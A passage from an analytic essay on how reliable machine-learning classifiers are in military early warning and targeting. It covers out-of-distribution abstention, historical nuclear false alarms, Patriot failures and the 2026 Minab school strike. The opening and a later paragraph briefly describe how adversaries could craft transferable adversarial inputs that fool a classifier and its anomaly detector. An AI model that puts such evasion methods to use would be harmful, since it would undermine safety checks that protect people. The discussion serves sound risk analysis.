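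A state that wanted to deceive a missile classifier would have a harder job than the Go researchers, who could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of their target. A foreign military can't normally query an American warning system at all. It would also have fewer options, because a missile has to obey physics, while a Go stone can go on any empty point. Every change to the missile's plume or path costs money and may reduce its range. These are real protections, but the lack of access is a weaker one than it seems, because the program trained against KataGo also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training. An attacker might therefore practise on its own classifier, trained on similar launches, and hope that the American system has the same weaknesses.

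### Declining to answer

If a system could recognise unfamiliar inputs, it could pass them to a person instead of answering, and a safety claim would have to cover only the familiar ones. The program would then be checking part of the assumption about its environment while it ran.

The simplest version has the program abstain whenever its confidence is low. In the Air Force's trial this would have achieved little, since the program was about 90% confident while most of its answers were wrong. A better method ignores the answer and measures how far the input lies from the training data. Suppose a radar like the one at Thule measures two things about each object: the time *t* it takes to pass from the lower fan to the upper one, and the strength *e* of its echo. Suppose also that the missiles in the training data took 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and had an average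 echo strength of 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If the two measurements vary independently, the distance D is given by

D² = ((t − 60)/15)² + ((e − 50)/5)²

Each bracket is the number of standard deviations between the object and the average. If the measurements follow the usual bell curve, only about 1% of ordinary missiles have a D² above 9.2, so engineers might set the program to abstain above that value.

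| Object | t | e | D² | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary missile | 75 | 45 | 2 | Classifies it |
| The moon | 1,200 | 52 | 5,776 | Abstains |
| New missile that climbs faster | 10 | 50 | 11 | Abstains |
| Decoy built to match a missile | 60 | 50 | 0 | Classifies it, as a missile |

With these invented figures, the detector would have flagged the moon even if nobody had thought of it beforehand, which is a great advantage over a list of known reflectors. But it would have done so only because the designers measured the time between fans. If they had recorded only echo strength, the moon's D² would have been 0.16, and the program would have treated it as an ordinary missile. When designers choose what to measure, they are assuming how an unfamiliar object will differ from familiar ones.

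For an image classifier, engineers usually take the measurements from inside the network, so the measurements depend on which features the network learned. In the desert tank detector's training data, *s* and *c* always agreed, so an anomaly detector that measured both would flag a dark truck on snow at once. But a network that had come to rely on darkness alone would not need to compute the outline of a turret. Its anomaly detector would register only that the truck was darker than the ground, like every tank in the training data. The network's reliance on darkness would cause it to mistake the truck for a tank and keep the anomaly detector from flagging the error.

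The table's last two rows show a different limit, which is that an object's distance from the training data does not indicate whether it is dangerous. A decoy that copies an ordinary missile resembles the training data more closely than a real missile of a new type does.

Testers also cannot measure how many unfamiliar inputs a detector misses without first collecting some. If they test it on snow, jungle and new camera angles and it catches 95% of them, that figure holds only for those kinds of input, in the proportions the testers chose. They still lack an operational profile, so they don't know which unfamiliar inputs will occur in use, or how often. An enemy who knows that there is a detector will also look for inputs that deceive both the detector and the model it protects.

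### What abstaining costs

How much trouble an abstention causes depends on what the program is for. Software that discards false tracks can abstain by leaving the track on the operator's screen. If it does this with 1% of the roughly 6,500 events that American operators handle each month, they have 65 extra tracks to check, about two a day. This adds a little work and slightly more false alarms, but it makes the software less likely to discard a real missile of an unfamiliar type. This is a good use of the method, even with an imperfect detector.

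Abstentions would be most frequent in an attack, when people would have the least time to deal with them. Suppose 300 missiles appear at once, jamming and decoys make half of them look unfamiliar, and one operator needs 30 seconds for each unfamiliar one. The operator would need 75 minutes, more than twice the flight time of the missiles. More operators would shorten this, but a command that staffed its centre for two doubtful tracks a day would have to find them immediately.

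A program that decides whether to raise the alarm has no equivalent of leaving the track on the screen, because when it abstains, officers still have to decide what the abstention means. Suppose a burst of abstentions always accompanies a real attack but also happens about once a year for harmless reasons, such as a new type of satellite or a sensor fault. Such a burst is then as informative as an alarm from a system that raises one false alarm a year. In calm times the cause would almost certainly be harmless and officers could safely wait, but in a serious crisis it would probably be an attack, and they would have to treat the burst as a warning. An enemy could also use jamming to cause repeated bursts until officers stopped reacting to them.

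## The record of nuclear early warning

Proofs and tests are done before anyone depends on a system, but early warning systems also have a record of use going back to about 1960. In that time, every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States or Russia has been false. The incidents below involved systems that did not learn from data, so they are evidence about AI only where a learned system would also have to make the assumption that failed.

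### What the official counts mean

The best counts come from the US Senate, which asked two of its members to investigate after two false alarms in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers at four command posts hold a missile display conference when a detection needs explaining. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and starts the first steps to help American forces survive. The third level, a missile attack conference, brings in the president.

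| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 | Reason for calling it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 | A sensor picked up something other than a threatening or ambiguous launch, or crews had repositioned or reconfigured a sensor |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 | A detection might have meant a threat to North America |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 | The possible threat needed senior officers |
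| Missile attack | 0 | 0 | The threat persisted |

In most of the routine cases nobody suspected an attack, so it would be wrong to report the total as thousands of false warnings of nuclear war. Even so, the number of routine cases rose from about four a day to about twelve, and the senators do not explain why.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences were triggered by real objects. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a rocket body falling out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise. In *Threat Assessment Conference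 Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom told Brzezinski that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

The other two conferences, in November 1979 and June 1980, began with computer faults, which the counts of display conferences leave out. NORAD told the senators that a computer or communications device sent false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. The official statistics therefore cover sensor errors in detail but contain almost nothing about computer faults, which set off half of the serious alarms.

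### November 1979: a test on the live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. Technicians had been testing software with a simulated Soviet attack, and the test data had somehow reached the live display. Officers reading the display had to assume that its data came from the sensors.

Defence secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. Some sensors also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, and officers there noticed within 60 seconds that something was wrong. The display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on the way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. Officers judged the attack spurious in less than six minutes. Fighters still took off in response to the alarm, as did the aircraft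 from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard.

Several details remain in dispute. A later National Security Archive publication reports that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD reached its conclusion after eight minutes. Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. But the Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews did and that bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and Kimball (2019) also reports a full alert. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he was defending the system to his president.

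The cause is uncertain too. Newspapers blamed a man who had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, shows that NORAD's commander did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused the error, and that NORAD could not reproduce it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get one for lack of money. After the error, the Air Force paid $16 million for a test centre away from the live system, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible, but a different fault caused the next false warning of an attack seven months later.

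### June 1980: twos among the zeros

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip began changing some of the zeros to twos.

At about 2:26 in the morning, the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within two minutes, the command had ordered its bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) reports that the command's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles six minutes after the first false display. Six minutes after that, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 that had supposedly already landed.

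Everyone who read those screens relied on the message matching what NORAD's computers had calculated. NORAD's own display got its data by another route and never showed any missiles, so the officers best able to judge the warning could not see what the others were seeing. The error became apparent because the sensors had detected nothing, and because the numbers shown differed between command posts and followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.

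Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes, but the last conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display. They say the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That explanation is odd, because the conference led the Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post. The Defense Department says the officer called the conference after the 220 missiles appeared, and that he asked NORAD for an assessment, which suggests he still had some doubt.

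NORAD then installed software to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration to see whether the fault would return. The fault returned on 6 June, the software failed to catch it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. GAO lists a threat assessment conference for that day as well, but a NORAD chronology, Budura (1980), *3/6 June False Indications*, lists only a missile display conference, which lasted about two minutes.

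The chip does not explain all the false readings. It inserted twos, but a screen at the backup command centre had briefly shown 9,000 missiles on 28 May, and one at the Pentagon showed six on 6 June. The chip also did not fail again in later tests, a result Carter marked with an exclamation mark when Brown reported it to him.

NORAD changed the format of the line check, added codes to detect corrupted messages and installed a screen that showed what it was sending out. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. These were sensible repairs to the fault that had occurred, but in 1985 GAO told Congress that "the false events have not stopped".

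The June alarm may also be the source of a famous story about the November one. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that in 1979 Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, called back to report 2,200, and called again to say it was a false alarm, a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. Kimball dates the calls to 3 June 1980. The missile numbers and the length of the alarm both fit June better. But Odom commented on the June conference, apparently to Brzezinski, "I monitored the call last night – eerie", which would be a strange thing to say if he had woken Brzezinski that night to report the alarm.

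### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker south of Moscow whose staff checked such warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reconstructs what the satellite probably detected.

The designers chose an orbit from which the satellites viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle. Reflected sunlight would have to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared, and they assumed this would keep it fainter than a missile's plume. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, a missile field in Montana and the satellite lined up, and clouds above most of the air could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, although an article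 in the AI Incident Database states it as fact.

Petrov decided that the alarm was false. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted a satellite system that had only just entered service. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that Soviet radars showed nothing. But the radars could detect warheads only as they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact, so they would also have shown nothing for the first half of the flight in a real attack. Petrov later said it took him 23 minutes to be sure.

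It is hard to tell how much depended on Petrov, though popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch anything. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's own account suggests that its officers were phoning him for more information. Material in the AI Incident Database records a disagreement over whether he told his superiors that the alarm was false. No public Soviet document shows what the General Staff believed that night or what it would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. His judgement clearly made a calm response easier, but nobody can show that a different judgement would have led to war.

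The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, so that two satellites always viewed the missile fields from very different angles. Programmers also changed the software to filter out such reflections. Petrov believed that the official investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for equipment put into service too soon.

### January 1995: a real rocket

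On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. By the usual account, a Russian radar crew thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to explode high up and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin. He said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase, which links the president to his commanders, for the first time.

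The radar correctly detected a large multistage rocket climbing over the Norwegian Sea. The error was to assume that the crew would know in advance about any harmless launch of that kind. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar station. Within several minutes the rocket's path showed that it was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Officials then revised the notification procedures. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow to share launch data, but it never opened.

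The evidence here is much thinner than for the American cases. Russia has not published an inquiry, and the claim that the alarm went so high rests mainly on Yeltsin's word. He was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have wanted to appear in command. Some specialists doubt that anyone in Moscow seriously believed an attack had begun.

### When two kinds of sensor agree

The American requirement that infrared satellites and radar agree gave protection in 1979 and 1980 only because command posts could check sensor data directly. The satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent their data straight to all four posts, which also received NORAD's processed version. If officers had seen only NORAD's display, a simulated attack could have included satellite detections and matching radar tracks, making the sensors seem to agree. Requiring agreement guards against errors that occur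 before the two data streams are combined, but officers need a separate route back to the sensors to catch errors introduced later.

In 1983 the requirement would have worked, since sunlit clouds do not return a missile's radar echo, but waiting for the radar would have used up about half the time before impact. In 1995 it would have failed. Russia's satellites monitored American missile fields and probably did not detect the Norwegian rocket, but a satellite that did would have confirmed the radar's report. Both sensors would have correctly detected a rocket without being able to determine its purpose. The same was true of the Soviet training launches in March 1980.

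The requirement did not apply to the first precautions either. The Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines twice in June 1980 because of a single screen, since bombers on the ground had only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater thought this was prudent, but an adversary may be able to detect such precautions. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond to it, starting a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

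### Normal accidents or high reliability

People who study organisations have drawn opposite lessons from records like this one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems are prone to unforeseen accidents when they are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see, and tight coupling means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought they were bound to happen eventually, not because they were common. Adding safeguards may not help, since each one can interact with the rest of the system.

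Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The June 1980 alarms fit it closely, because the faulty chip changed zeros in a message that NORAD sent only to check that its lines worked. Without that safeguard, the chip would have had no zeros to change. Sagan also argues that officials learn too little from such incidents because they blame a cheap chip or a careless technician rather than the design. The refusal to buy a test computer and Brown's assurance of November 1979 support this argument. So does the warning in a White House memorandum, published by the Office of the Historian, that outside experts would turn the warning system into "a circus or analysts' amusement park". But Brown did change his mind. By June 1980 he was telling Carter that the alarms had weakened his confidence in the computers and that another,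 unrelated fault might cause a further false alert.

High-reliability theorists such as Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credit overlapping checks, constant training, and letting junior staff act on what they see. The warning record also supports this view. In every case someone found the error by comparing the alarm with other information, and no alarm led to an attack. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machine.

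Perrow and Sagan explain well why the faults took everyone by surprise, and the high-reliability theorists explain why each alarm ended harmlessly. They disagree about whether the same checks would have held in worse conditions. Sagan asks what would have happened if Soviet test missiles had been in the air during one of the false displays, so that the sensors were also detecting missiles. The official counts give a rough estimate of how likely that was. There were 147 possible threats in 18 months. If each lasted ten minutes and a false display lasted thirty, fewer than one false display in a hundred would have overlapped with a possible threat. That is fairly reassuring for peacetime, but the counts from 1979 and 1980 do not cover a crisis, when officers would probably also be more willing to believe the display.

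### How much a clean record proves

No false alarm has led to a nuclear attack in the 66 years since the radar at Thule reported the rising moon. By the 3/*n* rule, this record rules out a risk above about 4.5% a year, but a 4% risk would still give an even chance of a nuclear war by false alarm within 17 years. Counting alarms instead of years doesn't give a better limit, because the 147 possible threats show only that each had less than about a 2% chance of leading to war, and there were about a hundred a year in 1979 and 1980.

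Even these weak limits assume that conditions were the same every year, though the weapons, sensors and procedures have all changed several times. The files are also incomplete. The alarm of 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012, when the Air Force's report on the November 1979 incident was still secret, and much less is known about the Soviet side. Any undisclosed alarms would suggest that the checks are better than they seem, but also that the equipment fails more often. People can study this record only because none of the alarms ended in a large nuclear war.

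The record therefore cannot provide an error rate for AI. Even complete files would not provide one, because a new classifier makes its own errors. The record is more useful for identifying assumptions that have already failed once.

### What a modern classifier would have done

The 1983 false alarm is the best case for machine learning. Software like the American false-track program could probably tell a patch of sunlit cloud from a missile that climbs and moves away, but only if its training data included such reflections. The Soviet satellites had only just entered regular service, so their archive that summer might have had no examples from that angle, and a program trained on it might have repeated the error. A program trained a few years later would have had plenty of examples. Neither program could have reasoned, as Petrov did, that a nuclear war would not start with only five missiles.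 Programmers could add a rule that five missiles are too few for an attack, but an enemy who knew the rule could exploit it by launching only five at first.

In June 1980 the result would have depended on where the classifier was. A classifier analysing sensor data at NORAD would have correctly reported no missiles, but the chip would then have corrupted its outgoing message. A classifier at the receiving end might well have noticed that the numbers made no sense. A few lines of ordinary code comparing the message sent with the message received would also have caught the error, and this is roughly what NORAD installed.

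A classifier that read NORAD's combined data would probably have repeated the error of November 1979, and with high confidence. Engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and the false attack was itself a simulation, so it could have matched the training data better than a real attack would. A check for unfamiliar inputs would have passed it for the same reason. Officers found the error by checking the separate satellite and radar displays, which they could not have done if the design had replaced those displays with one fused assessment.

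The Norwegian rocket would have been hard for any classifier because the radar had detected a real rocket. Software could have quickly calculated that it was not heading for Russia, but that calculation needs no machine learning. In the first minutes, before the path was clear, a program trained on submarine-launched missiles might have labelled it as one, as the radar crew reportedly did. To do better, the program would have needed Norway's notice of the launch, which somebody in Moscow would have had to enter in a database it could read.

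## The record of air defence and targeting in war

Nobody has used an early warning system during a nuclear attack, but armed forces use air defence and targeting systems in war, and some of their errors have killed people. Enough is public about three of these errors to identify the assumption that failed in each. Two involve the Patriot, an American air defence system whose software followed rules written by programmers and did not learn from data. The third involves Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, which includes machine learning.

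### Dhahran, 1991: a clock that ran too long

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and missile launchers, all mobile. The US Army designed it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War the Army instead used Patriots to guard fixed sites in Saudi Arabia and Israel against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that fly at about five times the speed of sound. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery guarding the air base there, which had been running for over 100 hours, did not fire at the Scud.

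Congress asked the General Accounting Office to find out why. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) confirms the Army's explanation, which the auditors had checked against the program's instructions. When the radar detected something that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be next and processed signals only from that area, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the computer treated it as a Scud. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moved the gate.

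The computer counted time in tenths of a second and then converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, the notation that computers use. It comes out as 0.000110011001100…, with the digits 0011 repeating for ever, much as one third is 0.333… in decimal. The Patriot could hold only 24 binary digits, so it cut the sequence short and lost about 0.000000095 seconds from every tenth of a second. In 100 hours there are 3.6 million tenths:

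3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred metres in that time. The auditors calculated how far the gate would move.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials said the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. At Dhahran the gate had shifted five times as far.

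The flaw hardly mattered in the use the Army had designed the system for. After four hours, the gate for an aircraft flying at twice the speed of sound would have been about 9 metres off. At Dhahran, the battery had run 25 times as long and the target was at least two and a half times as fast, so the same clock produced an error more than 60 times larger.

The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had connected data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do because they feared that the recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February the Army's Patriot office learned from the Israeli data that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The office confirmed the fault and released corrected software on 16 February. But its officials assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours, and they never used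 the Israeli data to calculate when a battery would stop working. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, and the battery would no longer work. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number. Any crew could have reset the clock by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

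In Zave and Jackson's formula, the assumption that "no battery runs for more than a few hours" was part of the domain knowledge. A million four-hour tests would have missed the fault, and the 3/*n* rule would have supported a very low failure rate, but only for four-hour runs. A second battery with the same software would not have helped if it had been running just as long. A learned tracker could fail in the same way, because it would take the time from the same clock and its builders would also have to make assumptions about how crews will use it.

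### Iraq, 2003: one error in a million

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, the Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged that it did this well. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight engagements succeeded. But in March and April Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. The US Army identifies the aircraft as a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

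The Patriot crews had no orders to defend against aircraft. They could fire at ballistic missiles and, to protect themselves, at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The system classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so each fell into a category the crews could fire at. The full report is secret, and the public summary does not explain what in the aircraft's tracks misled the software. A jet descending quickly towards a battery may have looked like a missile diving at it.

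A second check, which the military calls "identification, friend or foe", should have prevented the error. As the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* explains, a ground station can send a signal to an aircraft, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The Defense Science Board found that the version in use, Mode IV, performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

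An aircraft that does not reply to an identification signal may be hostile, or it may be friendly with faulty equipment. The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times that the choice was easy in this war because Iraq's air force was not flying, so there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane". If aircraft had failed to reply on 1% of the coalition's 41,000 flights, there would have been about 410 silent aircraft, none of them Iraqi. Postol was right about anything the system recognised as an aircraft, but the crews believed they were firing at missiles, which do not carry transponders, so they would not have expected a reply.

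The number of flights also explains why such a rare error happened at all. There were about 60 Patriot units in the war. If every unit could observe every flight, the software had 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. If it did so fatally once in a million observations, the expected number of shoot-downs would be

2,460,000 × 0.000001 ≈ 2.5

and the chance of getting through the war without one would be only about 9%. Many units were too far from many flights to observe them, so the real number of observations was probably smaller and the error rate higher, but an error rate that seems negligible for one flight still becomes an expected event over a whole campaign.

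Testing could hardly have shown that such mistaken shoot-downs would be rare. To expect only one in ten wars of this size, the Army would need an error rate below about one in 25 million observations. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that rate would take about 74 million observations without a mistaken shoot-down, as many as 30 such wars would produce.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the rate of friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which it called unacceptable. Two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft, and the other nine were against missiles. The error rate was therefore about one in a million if one counts every aircraft that a battery might have observed, and almost one in five if one counts only the objects at which it fired. Both figures are fair, since the first measures how well the software told aircraft from missiles and the second measures how far a crew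 could trust it when it reported a target. They differ so much because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, much as harmless events far outnumber attacks in missile warning.

The Defense Science Board also blamed how crews operated the system. The procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, which leaves no time for discussion, but Iraq fired nine missiles over 30 days. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. The board also wrote that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Other radars might have helped to identify the aircraft,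 but the communication links and software needed to combine their data with the Patriot's were lacking.

The board recommended repairing Mode IV, setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control. These are reasonable responses to the errors of 2003, but the board expected Patriots in future wars to face missiles and enemy aircraft at the same time. Taking longer to check each target would then make it more likely that a real missile got through, as one did at Dhahran.

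A machine-learning classifier might make fewer errors than the Patriot's rules did, but its developers would still have to demonstrate this over millions of friendly flights.

### Minab, 2026: an old label on a school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, whose report the Pentagon had not published. These officials may have seen all the evidence, but outsiders cannot check what they chose to pass on.

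Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. The investigative outlet Drop Site News counted at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, gives at least 157. Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 in the first days, but nobody had independently confirmed those figures when Fox News published *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

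The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show the two sharing a site in 2013. By 2016, the images show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. Bloomberg found that the dividing walls were apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters found that the school had also been online for years, in an investigation carried by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

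In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system that had no connection to the main military intelligence database. That database, which supplies information for targeting, continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. One possible reason nobody corrected the listing is that Iran's navy was not a priority. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea.

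It is less clear which pictures the targeting staff used. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that their images were about seven years old and did not show the school. That is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, which already showed the walls and the pitch, since an image from 2019 should have shown them too. The staff may have had older images than reported, or no one may have recognised a school from the changes the images showed.

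US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data into one picture that staff use to choose targets and coordinate operations. Before the war with Iran, it had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The Minab site became a recommended target for the first day, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders normally review each target after it is recommended, so several people could still have caught the error.

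The officials said some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They added that what users understand tools like Maven to do quite often comes to differ from what the contracts say.

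Palantir's denial is consistent with the public evidence. No published account describes Maven misreading an image of the school, and its poor performance at recognising objects in unfamiliar terrain seems to have played no part. On the available evidence, Maven processed the record as Central Command had entered it, and the record was wrong. But if staff relied on Maven to check the age of the data and it did not, the procedure had one safeguard fewer than they believed. Testing Maven against its specification would not have revealed this, because the mistake was in what the users believed about the specification.

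Combining data can also make a stale record look better supported than it is. If a map, a target list and a strike plan all take a site's label from the same database, they will agree even if the label is out of date. The officers who dismissed the false attack on NORAD's screens in 1979 could look at data straight from the sensors. At Minab, the equivalent would have been a recent image or the analyst's note.

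A warning based only on a record's age would have been easy to build but perhaps of little use. The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the target information before the war, so the warning might have appeared on much of the list. Searching for evidence that contradicts the label would be more useful. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was feasible before the strike, but it does not show how many errors the new functions miss.

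AI's contribution is hard to determine. The officials listed heavy reliance on it as one of several causes, along with the outdated intelligence, the rush to finalise targets and cuts in the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. A source told CNN that the intelligence "was obviously old info". Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site, though Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. Early reports also suggested that a chatbot might have picked the school. According to The New York Times, Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that Claude apparently played no decisive role.

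A wrong label could have led to the same strike with no AI involved. Maven's clearest contribution is probably speed, because a planner who spends minutes instead of hours on a list has less chance to notice an odd entry. Speed also allows a longer list, and then the arithmetic of 2003 applies. If one target record in a thousand had a fatal error of this kind, a first day with 1,000 targets would produce one such strike on average, and the chance of at least one would be 63%.

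Later reports have added more about responsibility than about causes. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports. The Pentagon's inquiry had by then been all but complete for months. In October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to keep it back until after the elections, while both houses of Congress were considering bills to force its release. The strike also features in the articles of impeachment that a Republican congressman introduced against the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, after those elections, according to CBS News' *Why is Hegseth facing impeachment?*

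### Assumptions that somebody could have checked

| | What worked as intended | Assumption that failed | Who already had evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Tracking, for the first hours after each restart | Crews restart the system every few hours | Israeli crews and the Army's Patriot office |
| Iraq, 2003 | Defence against ballistic missiles | Friendly aircraft identify themselves, and what looks like a missile is one | Units whose exercises had shown Mode IV failing |
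| Minab, 2026 | The missiles' guidance and, by Palantir's account, Maven | The database describes the site as it is now | The analyst who wrote the note of 2019 |

The Iraqi case fits the pattern least well because Mode IV failed at its task. In the other two cases, the equipment worked roughly as its makers had promised, but people were mistaken about its use or its data.

All of these assumptions could have been checked. The Army could have asked its crews how long they ran their batteries, and a new satellite image would have shown the school. These cases differ from the hardest ones in nuclear warning, where an enemy hides the decoy or nobody has ever observed the event. They support Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal that developers write down their model of the world, because someone could have checked a written limit of 20 hours, or a date beside the label on the Minab site, against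 the facts. They would also have had to keep checking for as long as the system was in use.

Hindsight makes warnings look easier to act on than they were. After a disaster, investigators search for earlier warnings and usually find some. They do not count the many other notes and odd readings that turned out to be harmless, which the same officials would also have had to follow up.

### The missing denominator

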